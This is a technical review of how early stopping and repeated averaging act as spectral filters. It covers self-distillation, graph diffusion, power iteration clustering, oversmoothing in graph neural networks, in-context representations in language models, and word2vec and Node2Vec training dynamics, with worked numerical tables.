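They tested two rounds on three public regression datasets. On an air quality dataset, the test error was 2.01 with ridge, 1.99 with one round and 1.06 with two, which is 47 per cent lower than with ridge. There was no gain on a dataset of household energy use. With the weights chosen for air quality, −0.9 and −16.2, the filter multiplies some components of the labels by almost 3, but under the noise model of the earlier sections, the best factor at the training inputs never exceeds 1. The improvement may therefore reflect some difference between the training and test data, and it is weak evidence that extra smoothing helps.

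Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, extended the theory to predictions at new inputs, with the numbers of features and examples growing in proportion. In their main model, the inputs vary equally in all directions except for a few "spikes", which have extra variance. If there are three spikes of different strengths, three rounds of self-distillation with well-chosen weights and penalties reach the lowest error of any continuous spectral filter, and fewer rounds do not. That error is strictly lower than that of ridge, principal component regression or gradient descent stopped after any finite number of steps. Without spikes, a single ridge fit is optimal.

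The optimal procedure differs greatly from plain repeated smoothing, since all but one of its ridge penalties are negative. Its advantage comes from having more settings to adjust. Each round adds a penalty and a weight, whereas gradient descent with a fixed step size has only its stopping time. These settings must be chosen using the data, and Lecoiu and colleagues developed a form of generalised cross-validation to do this. They proved that, in the limit of large samples, the fit predicts as well as one with the best possible settings.

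## Random walks, power iteration and repeated averaging on graphs

Repeatedly averaging each vertex's value with its neighbours' values acts as a filter that progressively removes the signal's components along some eigendirections of the graph. Heat spreads through a network in this way, and a deep graph neural network treats its inputs similarly. Time here means the number of diffusion steps or layers, or the length of context, not the number of training steps.

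### Heat diffusion

Heat crosses an edge at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between its ends. If the vector f holds the temperatures of all the vertices, then

df/dt = −Lf,

where L is the graph Laplacian. Along an eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue μ, this becomes da/dt = −μa, so the component at time t is exp(−μt) times its starting value. Jagged patterns have large eigenvalues and vanish first. On a connected graph only the constant pattern has μ = 0, so every vertex eventually reaches the average temperature.

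Venkatasubramanian, Moushegian and colleagues (2026) derive the same filter for discrete steps, in a proposed replacement for the attention layers of language models. Each step is a gradient step of size η on the sum of squared differences across the edges, and multiplies each component by 1 − 2ημ. Gradient descent can therefore also be a removing filter, if the loss contains no labels and the starting point contains every component.

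The second-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue determines how long the last differences take to fade, and it depends on how well connected the graph is. A formula from Venkatasubramanian and colleagues gives 0.0039 for a ring of 100 vertices joined only to their immediate neighbours. If each vertex is joined to the ten nearest on either side, the eigenvalue is 1.49, and the differences fade almost 400 times as fast.

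### Two clusters joined by one edge

Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with Laplacian eigenvalues 0, 0.44, 3 (three times) and 4.56. The eigenvector for 0.44 is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1), positive on one triangle and negative on the other. The next table shows how six units of heat spread from a vertex of the left triangle that is not on the joining edge.

| Time t | Left triangle | Right triangle | Cluster pattern left | Finer patterns left, at most |
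|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 4.96, 0.52, 0.49 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.957 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 2.01, 1.71, 1.41 | 0.49, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.645 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 1.55, 1.53, 1.30 | 0.69, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.416 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.02, 1.02, 1.01 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

At t = 0.1 the temperatures mostly show where the heat started. Later they show which triangle a vertex belongs to, and at t = 10 they show almost nothing about either.

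Suppose we want to keep at least half of the cluster pattern and at most 5 per cent of every finer pattern. The window of suitable stopping times then runs from t = 1.0 to t = 1.6. For two clusters of ten vertices, with every pair inside a cluster joined, the window runs from 0.3 to 4.1. Such a window exists exactly when the third-smallest Laplacian eigenvalue is at least 4.3 times the second-smallest. On the four-point path the ratio is only 3.4, so no stopping time isolates the slope this well.

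### Power iteration

Power iteration is a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix, rescaling the result to a fixed size each time. After k steps the matrix has multiplied a component with eigenvalue ω by ωᵏ, but the rescaling divides all the components by the same number, so only the ratios of eigenvalues matter. With eigenvalues of 10 and 9, or of 0.10 and 0.09, the ratio of the second component to the first falls to 35 per cent of its initial value after ten steps and to 0.5 per cent after fifty.

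To cluster a graph, one can apply power iteration to D⁻¹A, the matrix that replaces each vertex's value with the average of its neighbours' values. Its eigenvalues are 1 − μ, where μ is now an eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, and its leading eigenvector is constant. Running the iteration to convergence therefore gives every vertex the same value, which contains no information about clusters.

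Lin and Cohen (2010), in *Power Iteration Clustering*, deliberately stop power iteration before it converges. In their illustration, the points form a small disc inside two concentric rings. By step 400, points in the same group had nearly equal values, and each of the three groups had a distinct value. At step 1,000 the groups' values were still distinct but were slowly moving closer together.

The change per step varies rapidly while the finer patterns are dying out and becomes nearly steady once only the slow patterns remain. The stopping rule therefore ends the run when, at every one of the n vertices, the change differs from the previous step's change by at most 0.00001/n. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the vertices by each one's single final value.

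Lin and Cohen tested their method on ten labelled datasets and measured purity, the share of items that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Their method averaged 0.86, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two standard methods that compute eigenvectors. Three datasets account for most of the gain. On one of them, a network of 1,222 political blogs, purity was 0.96, compared with 0.52 for both standard methods.

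Much of the gain seems to come from using more eigenvectors while giving the trailing ones less influence. When Lin and Cohen gave one of the standard methods ten eigenvectors and multiplied each by its eigenvalue, average purity rose to 0.85. Early-stopped power iteration weights eigenvectors this way without computing them. On an artificial graph with a million edges, it took 34 milliseconds, while the faster of two eigenvector computations took 42 seconds.

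Boutsidis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Clustering via the Power Method*, later proved that a small number of power iterations gives nearly optimal clusters. Their theorem bounds the loss relative to clustering on the exact eigenvectors, but it doesn't explain why stopping before convergence can do better.

The starting vector can also decide whether the method works. Lin and Cohen usually start from the vertex degrees, which for the two triangles are (2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2). This vector has no component along the cluster pattern because the two halves mirror each other, so no stopping time can separate the triangles. A random start almost always can. With many clusters, two may end up at the same value by chance, so Lin and Cohen suggest combining several random starts.

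### The problem that an unfinished walk solves exactly

The eigenvector with the smallest nonzero Laplacian eigenvalue separates the clusters. A short diffusion from a random start only roughly approximates it. Mahoney and Orecchia (2010), in *Implementing regularization implicitly via approximate eigenvector computation*, proved that three procedures of this kind exactly solve a slightly different problem.

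The eigenvector for the smallest nontrivial eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian L minimises xᵀLx, the roughness of x, over unit vectors perpendicular to the trivial eigenvector. Mahoney and Orecchia replace the single vector with a probability distribution over such vectors. A matrix X with trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues describes the distribution, and the average roughness is the trace of LX. This trace is linear in X, so minimising it over such matrices is a semidefinite program. If the smallest nontrivial eigenvalue is not repeated, the solution puts all the probability on its eigenvector.

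They then add a regulariser F(X)/t, which spreads the probability over more directions. A larger t makes the regulariser weaker. The solution has the same eigenvectors as L, so the problem reduces to choosing a share x for each eigendirection, with the shares adding up to 1. Each regulariser is a sum of one function φ over the shares, and setting the derivative to zero gives

φ′(x) = t(c − μ),

where the constant c makes the shares add up correctly.

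For the generalised entropy, φ(x) = x log x − x and φ′(x) = log x, so the share is proportional to exp(−μt), which is the heat kernel at time t. For the log-determinant, φ(x) = −log x and the share is 1/(t(μ − c)). This has the form of PageRank, a random walk that returns to its starting distribution with probability γ at each step. For the p-norm regulariser, φ(x) = xᵖ/p and the share is [t(c − μ)]^(1/(p − 1)). A lazy random walk, which stays put with probability h at each step, has factors of this form after 1/(p − 1) steps.

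The last column of the table gives the share of the cluster pattern for the two triangles. Their nontrivial normalised eigenvalues are 0.20, 1.17, 1.5 (twice) and 1.63.

| Procedure | Regulariser F(X) | Factor at eigenvalue μ | Share of cluster pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat kernel, t = 3 | Generalised entropy, tr(X log X) − tr X | exp(−μt) | 90% |
| PageRank, γ = 0.25 | Log-determinant, −log det X | γ/(γ + (1 − γ)μ) | 45% |
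| Lazy walk, h = ½, k = 6 steps | p-norm, tr(Xᵖ)/p with p = 1 + 1/k | (1 − (1 − h)μ)ᵏ | 99% |

All three settings keep between 52 and 62 per cent of the cluster pattern, but very different amounts of the finer patterns. With ρ = γ/(1 − γ), the PageRank factor is ρ/(μ + ρ), the fraction that ridge regression leaves unfitted at eigenvalue μ. The heat kernel's factor is likewise the fraction that gradient flow leaves unfitted. As μ grows, the PageRank factor falls much more slowly than the heat kernel's, which is also how ridge regression differs from early stopping.

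The correspondence has limits. On this graph, PageRank's share of the cluster pattern rises only to 64 per cent as γ goes to zero, so ordinary PageRank solves the log-determinant problem only when the regulariser is fairly strong, with t below 7.7. The lazy walk also needs to be lazy enough that none of its factors is negative, which h ≥ ½ guarantees.

The theorem shows which problem each procedure solves, but not whether its solution is closer to the truth when the graph is noisy. Mahoney and Orecchia offer an intuition for why it might be. The leading eigenvector of a noisy matrix reflects the noise in that matrix, and the vector produced by about three power iterations, which still contains other eigenvectors, may be closer to the true direction. Mahoney (2012), in *Approximate Computation and Implicit Regularization for Very Large-scale Data Analysis*, extends the argument to other problems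 and concludes that an approximate algorithm can be both faster and better than an exact one.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network makes predictions about vertices, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network. Each layer averages the features of each vertex (the numbers that describe it) over its neighbours and then applies a learned transformation, so more layers mean more averaging. Oversmoothing occurs when averaging has made the vertices too similar for a classifier to separate.

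Keriven (2022), in *Not too little, not too much*, proved for two simplified models that some finite number of averaging steps gives a lower error than none or infinitely many. The only learned part of each model is a ridge regression on the averaged features. In the regression model, the labels depend on hidden properties of the vertices, and the observed features contain only part of that information. Stronger edges connect vertices with similar hidden properties. One averaging step then keeps about v/(1 + v) of any direction in which the hidden properties have variance v.

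Suppose there are two such directions, with variances 2 and ½, and the labels depend only on the first. The single observed feature mixes the two equally. Each step keeps two thirds of the first direction and one third of the second. With a ridge penalty of 0.01, Keriven's formula gives these errors as a share of the label variance.

| Averaging steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
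| Error | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The error falls while the irrelevant direction fades. It rises later because the useful direction also shrinks and the ridge penalty then suppresses that direction. Keriven proved the formula only for zero and one step, but its extension to more steps matched simulations well.

Averaging raises the error from the first step if the labels depend on the direction with less variance. In that case neighbouring vertices tend to have different labels, so averaging removes the signal faster than the noise. With a variance of ½ in the useful direction and 1 in the other, the first step raises the error from 0.67 to 0.82.

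### Why a few steps are usually enough

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* why the best number of averaging steps is small even on large graphs. In their model, a graph has two classes of equal size, and each vertex has one noisy feature whose mean depends on its class. Two vertices share an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and q otherwise. Each averaging step reduces the noise within each class but also mixes the classes, multiplying the gap between their means by (p − q)/(p + q).

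The noise falls quickly only while the averages are still taking in new vertices, and on a graph with N vertices its variance can never drop below 1/N of its original value. Suppose N is a million, the gap halves at every step, and the variance falls a hundredfold per step until it reaches that limit, after three steps. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation of the noise is then 5 times its starting value after one step, 25 after two and 125 after three. A fourth step halves the gap again without reducing the noise, so the ratio drops to 62.5 times its starting value.

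Wu, Chen and colleagues show that this turning point comes after at most a constant times log N/log log N steps. For a million vertices, the expression log N/log log N is between 5 and 8, depending on the base of the logarithm. Many real graphs have short paths between most vertices, whereas images resemble large grids with long paths, which may be why image networks benefit from many more layers.

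A common remedy mixes the original features back in at every layer, which makes the averaging equivalent to PageRank. If p = 3q and the original features have a weight of 0.1, at least 18 per cent of the gap between the classes remains after any number of steps. But mixing also keeps noise that plain averaging would remove. In the theory and simulations of Wu, Chen and colleagues, mixing made very deep models more reliable, but its best accuracy on large or strongly clustered graphs was lower than that of plain averaging.

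### How much oversmoothing matters in trained networks

Learned transformations can rescale the features at every layer, as in power iteration, so the features may become nearly parallel without becoming small. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) therefore treats oversmoothing as a special case of rank collapse, in which all the features align with the dominant eigenvector of the averaging matrix. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that if a graph has several separate parts, one such direction remains for each part.

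Researchers usually measure oversmoothing with Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared differences between neighbours and so can stay high if the features grow while they align. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) found that drops in the features' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they use, tracked the loss of accuracy much more closely than Dirichlet energy did.

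Deep networks also fail for reasons other than smoothing. On three citation graphs, Wu, Chen and colleagues compared networks that learned a transformation in every layer with networks that only averaged and then trained a final classifier. The two performed about equally when shallow, but beyond ten layers the networks with learned transformations were much worse. *Backward Oversmoothing* (2025), also by Keriven, attributes part of this difficulty to the training signal, which passes back through the same averaging and becomes smooth as well.

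In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) argue that oversmoothing has little practical importance on standard benchmarks. They trained networks with 2 to 64 layers. On the Cora citation dataset, a plain network's accuracy fell from 77.1 per cent with 2 layers to 36.0 per cent with 8 and 31.9 per cent with 16. GCNII, a design that mixes the original features back in, avoided this collapse but didn't benefit from the added depth, scoring 76.3 per cent with both 2 and 64 layers.

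They suggest that distant vertices often contain little information about a label, so averaging over them would not help even without oversmoothing. Accuracy dropped before their similarity measure did on two of the datasets, which supports this explanation. Some extra depth helped on one dataset, where GCNII improved from 56.9 per cent with 2 layers to 65.1 per cent with 4.

### Representations that form in context

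Repeated averaging may also explain how a language model represents words in a long prompt. Park and colleagues (2024) gave a trained model a random walk on a graph whose vertices were ordinary words. As the prompt grew longer, the model's internal representations of the words became arranged like the graph, although the prompt never described the graph directly and the model's weights did not change.

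In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) proved that such an arrangement follows from certain patterns of attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier positions. Within a layer, the representations of each word converge to a single vector as the context grows, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the position. From layer to layer, attention averages each word's vector with those of its neighbours on the graph, much like a step of a lazy random walk. Components along the trailing directions therefore vanish relative to those along the leading non-constant directions.

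The theorem holds as the context length, and then the number of layers, goes to infinity. It also requires that the other operations in each layer don't amplify the trailing directions enough to cancel the averaging. Most importantly, Yang and colleagues assume the form of the attention instead of deriving it. In their model, each position attends to a mixture of the same word, its graph neighbours, all words and the first position in the prompt. They report that these four types account for more than 70 per cent of the attention connections in real models.

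Tests on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the prediction. After more than 2,000 words of context, the two main directions of variation in the representations closely matched the second and third eigenvectors of the graph, which the theory reweights by how often the walk visits each word. Across the layers, total roughness fell while the components along the smoothest directions grew. This explains why the roughness approaches a positive level instead of zero.

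Yang and colleagues also predicted that the model would tolerate occasional errors in the walk. They replaced 1 per cent of the steps with jumps to random words. Once the context was long enough, the model's predicted next words always followed real edges of the graph. This is weaker evidence for the spectral explanation, because a method that only counted which words most often follow each other would also ignore rare jumps.

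## Word and graph embeddings, where time filters in opposite directions

An embedding gives each word, or each vertex of a graph, a vector, and training adjusts the vectors until related items have similar ones. Each coordinate of the vectors is a pattern over the vocabulary or the graph, so it can be split into eigendirections. Two analyses of such training found that longer training had opposite effects, adding trailing directions in a model of word embeddings and removing them in a model of graph embeddings.

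Both models score a pair of items by the inner product of their vectors and learn by gradient descent from items that occur together. They differ mainly in the size of their starting vectors and in their loss.

### Turning word2vec into a matrix problem

Mikolov and colleagues published the word-embedding method word2vec in 2013. It trains word vectors to make the inner product x large for words that occur near each other in text and small for words drawn at random. The loss is log(1 + exp(−x)) for a pair from the text and log(1 + exp(x)) for a random pair.

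In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) made the training solvable by replacing both curves with their quadratic approximations around x = 0. The first becomes log 2 − x/2 + x²/8, and the second becomes log 2 + x/2 + x²/8. The new loss is quadratic in x but quartic in the embeddings, because x is a product of two of them.

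They proved that this loss equals a constant plus a multiple of ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where the rows of W are the embeddings. In the simplest version, the matrix M has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would if they occurred independently. The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that does so three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never occurs together. Training therefore factorises a table of co-occurrence statistics.

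The proof requires every pair of words to have the same total weight in the loss, however common the words are. The usual word2vec settings roughly meet this requirement, partly because they skip many occurrences of very frequent words.

### S-shaped learning from a tiny start

In this section λ denotes an eigenvalue of M, not of a kernel matrix. Write u for the squared size of the embeddings along the matching eigendirection, and s²(0) for its starting value. If the embeddings start out aligned with the eigenvectors of M, gradient flow gives each direction its own equation,

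u′ = u(λ − u).

With a fixed kernel, the corresponding equation was a′ = λ(b − a), so a component moved fastest at the start. Here the speed is also proportional to u, because the model multiplies two embeddings together and the gradient for each one contains the other. Tiny embeddings therefore produce tiny gradients, and a component that starts at exactly zero never moves.

The solution is an S-curve,

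u(t) = λ/[1 + (λ/s²(0) − 1) exp(−λt)].

The component first grows exponentially at rate λ, then levels off at λ. It passes the halfway point at about

t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²(0)).

For s²(0) = 0.0001, that time is about 2.6 for λ = 4 and 9.2 for λ = 1. The next table gives the fraction of the final value that each component has reached.

| Eigenvalue λ | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 | t = 6 | t = 9.2 | t = 12 |
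|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.497 | 0.942 |

A run that stops anywhere between t = 4 and t = 6 has fitted almost all of the first direction and almost none of the second. A fixed kernel can't separate them this sharply. By the time it has fitted 99 per cent of a direction with λ = 4, it has also fitted 68 per cent of one with λ = 1. On the S-curve, only 0.4 per cent of the second direction is fitted when the first reaches 99 per cent.

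The filter's boundary is correspondingly narrow. At t = 9.2, the fraction rises from 10 to 90 per cent between eigenvalues of 0.73 and 1.26, a factor of 1.7, compared with a factor of 22 for gradient flow on a fixed kernel. A smaller initial value narrows the boundary further. With s²(0) = 0.00000001, the two halfway times become 5.0 and 18.4, and the gap between them grows from 6.6 to 13.5.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had derived these curves in 2013 for two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another. Their solution assumes squared error, inputs that vary equally in every direction, and starting weights aligned with the target. Each singular value of the two matrices' product (the factor by which the product scales one direction) follows its own S-curve, and those with the largest target values rise first.

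Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, give the equation for a product of D matrices. If σ is a singular value of the product and μ is its target, then

σ′ = D σ^(2 − 2/D) (μ − σ).

One matrix (D = 1) gives the exponential approach of a fixed kernel, and two give the logistic equation again, at twice the speed. Greater depth lengthens the initial delay. Starting from σ = 0.0001 with μ = 1, σ reaches half of μ at t = 0.7 for one matrix, 4.6 for two and 20.7 for three.

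Directions usually emerge in order from large to small eigenvalues, but this order is not guaranteed. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes starting conditions that break it. The formula for the halfway time shows one way this can happen. If the direction with λ = 4 starts at 10⁻¹² and the one with λ = 1 starts at 0.01, their halfway times are 7.3 and 4.6, so the direction with the smaller eigenvalue reaches its halfway point first.

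Real embeddings start at random, so they are not aligned with M at first. Karkada and colleagues derived the same curves for random starts in the limit where the initial embeddings become vanishingly small. In this limit, the directions line up while the embeddings are still tiny. The derivation drops terms that become small in the limit, and they leave a rigorous bound on those terms to future work. The exact solution for an aligned start has been proved.

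### The Wikipedia experiment

To test the approximation, Karkada and colleagues trained 200-dimensional embeddings on 2.00 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words. They compared their simplified model with word2vec on analogies such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?" To complete an analogy, a model adds the difference between two word vectors to a third and finds the nearest word.

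| Method | Analogies completed correctly |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained by gradient descent | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% |
| Factorisation of log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), with negative entries set to zero | 50.6% |
| Factorisation of log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) | 8.4% |

The logarithm in the last row is the classical target for word2vec, and it would be the exact solution if the embeddings had enough dimensions. With only 200, too much of their capacity goes to fitting pairs that rarely or never occur together, because the logarithms for those pairs are extremely negative. The entries of M avoid this problem because they never fall below −2.

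The singular values rose one after another, close to the predicted curves, even though training used random batches and initial weights that were not especially small. The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. By about the hundredth direction, the most strongly associated words no longer had an obvious theme.

A separate experiment on 41 million words tested each simplification alone. The quartic approximation hardly changed how the singular values grew, though without it the model's weights started to diverge late in training, as often happens with logistic losses. The clean separation between directions came from the equal weighting of word pairs.

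Stopping early therefore limits the number of directions in the embeddings, much as choosing fewer dimensions does. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same correspondence and treats later directions as progressively finer distinctions between words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also starts from the link between co-occurrence and leading eigendirections.

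It is less clear whether fewer directions make better embeddings. Karkada and colleagues took groups of word pairs with the same relation, such as "went" and "going", and measured how strongly the difference vectors shared a common direction. As more directions entered, this signal rose relative to the noise and then fell. They varied the number of dimensions instead of the training time and relied on the theory to equate the two. Accuracy on analogies often stayed high even as the signal weakened, because extra dimensions also move competing words further away. The result supports early stopping as a way to get cleaner geometry, but not necessarily higher accuracy on analogies.

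### Graph embeddings that start large

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied how models memorise the edges of a graph. They found that transformers, though trained only on single edges, gave the vertices positions that reflected the shape of the whole graph. To look for the cause, they studied a very simple version of Node2Vec, a method for embedding vertices.

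Given vertex i, this model predicts a neighbour j with probability

p(i, j) = exp(vᵢ·vⱼ)/Σₖ exp(vᵢ·vₖ),

where the v's are the embeddings and the sum covers all vertices. Training uses the full cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(i, j) over the true neighbours. If P is the matrix of these probabilities and V has the embeddings as its rows, each step of gradient descent changes V by

ΔV = ηCV, with C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

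D⁻¹A contains the true neighbour probabilities, so C measures how far the predictions are from the truth. A component along an eigendirection of C grows if the corresponding eigenvalue is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

Suppose the starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular. Each one then has a far larger inner product with itself than with any other, so the model predicts that every vertex is its own neighbour. P is close to the identity matrix, and C is close to

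−L = −[(I − D⁻¹A) + (I − D⁻¹A)ᵀ],

the negative of a normalised Laplacian. Training therefore begins like heat diffusion, and the trailing components shrink fastest.

Unlike in heat diffusion, C then changes. As the vectors of neighbouring vertices become more alike, the model assigns less probability to the vertex itself, and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. The eigenvalues of the leading directions start closest to zero and tend to reach it first, so the components of V along these directions stop shrinking while they are still sizeable. The trailing components continue to decay. In the end CV is zero because V contains only directions whose eigenvalues have reached zero.

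Earlier explanations of why such embeddings favour leading directions relied on some added restriction: too few dimensions to represent the whole graph, an explicit penalty, early stopping or training on longer walks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 100-dimensional embeddings on graphs with fewer than 100 vertices, using no penalty and only immediate neighbours. On a cycle and a grid, the embeddings still occupied only two dimensions.

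The support for this account varies from step to step.

| Step in the account | Support |
|---|---|
| The update has the form ΔV = ηCV | Proved |
| C starts near the negative Laplacian | Follows from assuming a large, nearly perpendicular start |
| The eigenvectors stay the same during training | Rests on a match between the eigenvectors of P + Pᵀ and VVᵀ that the researchers observed but could not explain |
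| The eigenvalues of C rise to zero, leading ones first | Informal argument, assuming similar degrees and vector lengths |
| Only leading directions remain in V | Informal argument from the previous steps, and observation on small graphs |

The third step is the main gap. Computing P applies an exponential to each entry of VVᵀ and then rescales each row, which in general changes a matrix's eigenvectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also leave open how fast the embeddings converge and exactly what they converge to.

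### Two opposite reasons to stop

In the word model, the reason to stop is to keep trailing directions out. In the graph model, an early stop would preserve them.

The graph model may need early stopping for a different reason. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of C was slightly above zero and belonged to a nearly constant pattern, which therefore grows. If this pattern dominated, every vertex would have almost the same vector, as happens after too many averaging steps in a graph neural network. Stopping early would prevent this.

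They suggest that the asymmetry of D⁻¹A causes the positive eigenvalue, and a short calculation supports them. Every row of D⁻¹A and of P sums to 1, so xᵀCx is zero when x is the constant pattern. On a graph with unequal degrees, the constant pattern is generally not an eigenvector of C. When it is not, the largest eigenvalue of C must be positive, because C is symmetric. On the four-point path with P equal to the identity, the largest eigenvalue is 0.08, and its eigenvector, (0.72, 1, 1, 0.72), is roughly constant. The slope-like pattern has an eigenvalue of −0.92.

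This shows that the growth can begin, but not that it continues, because P changes during training and the positive eigenvalue could disappear. The small-graph runs that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe settled on useful embeddings instead of collapsing, so the danger is mostly theoretical so far.

### Separating the starting size from the loss

The word model uses a tiny initialization and a squared loss, while the graph model uses a large initialization and cross-entropy. Either difference could explain why the filters run in opposite directions.

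The logistic equation u′ = u(λ − u) shows the effect of a large starting value alone. If u starts above λ, the right-hand side is negative and the component shrinks. The next table is calculated from this equation, with every component starting at u = 8.

| Eigenvalue λ | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.04 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
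| −1 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

So a squared loss can also shrink components, but each one shrinks only as far as its target λ. Directions with positive eigenvalues remain, including the weaker ones. A direction with λ = 0 disappears slowly, with u falling roughly as 1/t. Sabanayagam and Lucey find the same slow decay for gradient descent on products of matrices when the target is zero.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied models trained with cross-entropy to predict the next word from the preceding text. With small starting weights, the directions that ended up largest also began to grow first. In a small transformer, broad categories such as animals and plants appeared by the 20th pass through the data, and finer ones between the 40th and the 200th. In this setting, the embeddings eventually grow without limit and converge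 only in direction.

Cross-entropy alone therefore doesn't produce a removing filter. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis proved the order of learning only for squared loss, and their model has separate vectors for words and contexts, so their setting differs from that of the graph model in more than the starting size.

A ring of 12 vertices makes the comparison cleaner. If all the starting vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the ring's symmetry keeps the eigenvectors of C fixed, so the update ΔV = ηCV splits exactly into separate directions, each a wave that rises and falls a whole number of times around the ring. The table gives the eigenvalues of C, calculated from the update equation.

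| Pattern around the ring | Large start | Tiny start | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One wave | −0.27 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Two waves | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Three waves | −2.00 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Six waves (alternating) | −4.00 | −2.00 | −2.06 |

With a tiny start, the model initially gives all vertices equal probability, which changes the signs. The patterns with one and two waves now grow, and the smoother one grows faster. Training on the same loss therefore begins by adding leading directions when the start is tiny and by removing trailing ones when it is large.

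Both starts end in the same state. Only the single wave remains, apart from the constant pattern, which does not affect the predictions. The single wave has two independent positions around the ring, so the embedding is two-dimensional, as in the experiment on the cycle. From a tiny start, the pattern with two waves first grows and later disappears.

With a squared loss and D⁻¹A as the target, the logistic equation would leave the single wave at 0.87 and the double wave at 0.50, from either starting point. Cross-entropy removes the double wave because the exponential in P turns a single wave in the inner products into a sharper peak, which contains some of the double wave. At the end of training, P contains more of the double wave than D⁻¹A does, so the double wave's eigenvalue in C is negative.

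In these calculations, the starting size determines whether components grow or shrink at first, and the loss determines which ones remain. A large starting size and cross-entropy loss together explain why training removes components in the graph model. The ring is an especially symmetric graph, so this behavior may not hold for every graph.

The starting point can also strongly affect the course of training without changing the final result. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study a linear network that learns about objects with two shapes and two colours. They test whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red and blue objects by measuring the cosine of the angle between the two directions. One eigendirection carries shape, and another carries the interaction between shape and colour. This interaction makes the two directions differ.

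In their exact solution, every non-zero start leads to the same final cosine, which depends on the ratio of interaction strength to shape strength in the inputs and the same ratio in the targets. If the product of the two ratios is 0.25, the final cosine is 0.33. When the interaction is the weaker direction, as it is here, a network with a tiny start learns shape long before the interaction. With a small enough start, the cosine comes arbitrarily close to 1 during training before it settles at its final value.

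The time spent near that peak grows in proportion to the logarithm of one over the starting size, as does the gap between the S-curves for words. If the starting size is very small, a run of ordinary length could end near the peak, and its result would look permanent. The theory assumes that the output layer is always at its best setting. In small image networks that violate this assumption, larger starting weights also lowered the best cosine reached during training.

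### A weighted loss that removes the order

The order of learning also depends on how much weight the loss gives each example. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses classification when some classes have many more examples than others. The model is again a product of two matrices trained with squared loss, so it learns each distinction between classes along an S-curve. The time this takes is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the distinction's singular value in the label matrix.

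A model with four classes, two of them ten times as common as the other two, has three distinctions to learn. Weighting each example by the inverse square root of its class frequency multiplies the learning speed of each distinction by a different factor. The formulas give the following learning times, in units that depend on the starting size.

| Distinction | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
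| Between the two common classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Between common and rare classes | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Between the two rare classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A run that stops at 0.6 has learned all three distinctions with the weighted loss, but with the ordinary loss it has not learned to tell the rare classes apart. Both runs converge to the same labels because the model has enough parameters to fit them exactly. The loss weights therefore matter only if training stops early, and with them the stopping time has little effect on which distinctions the model learns.

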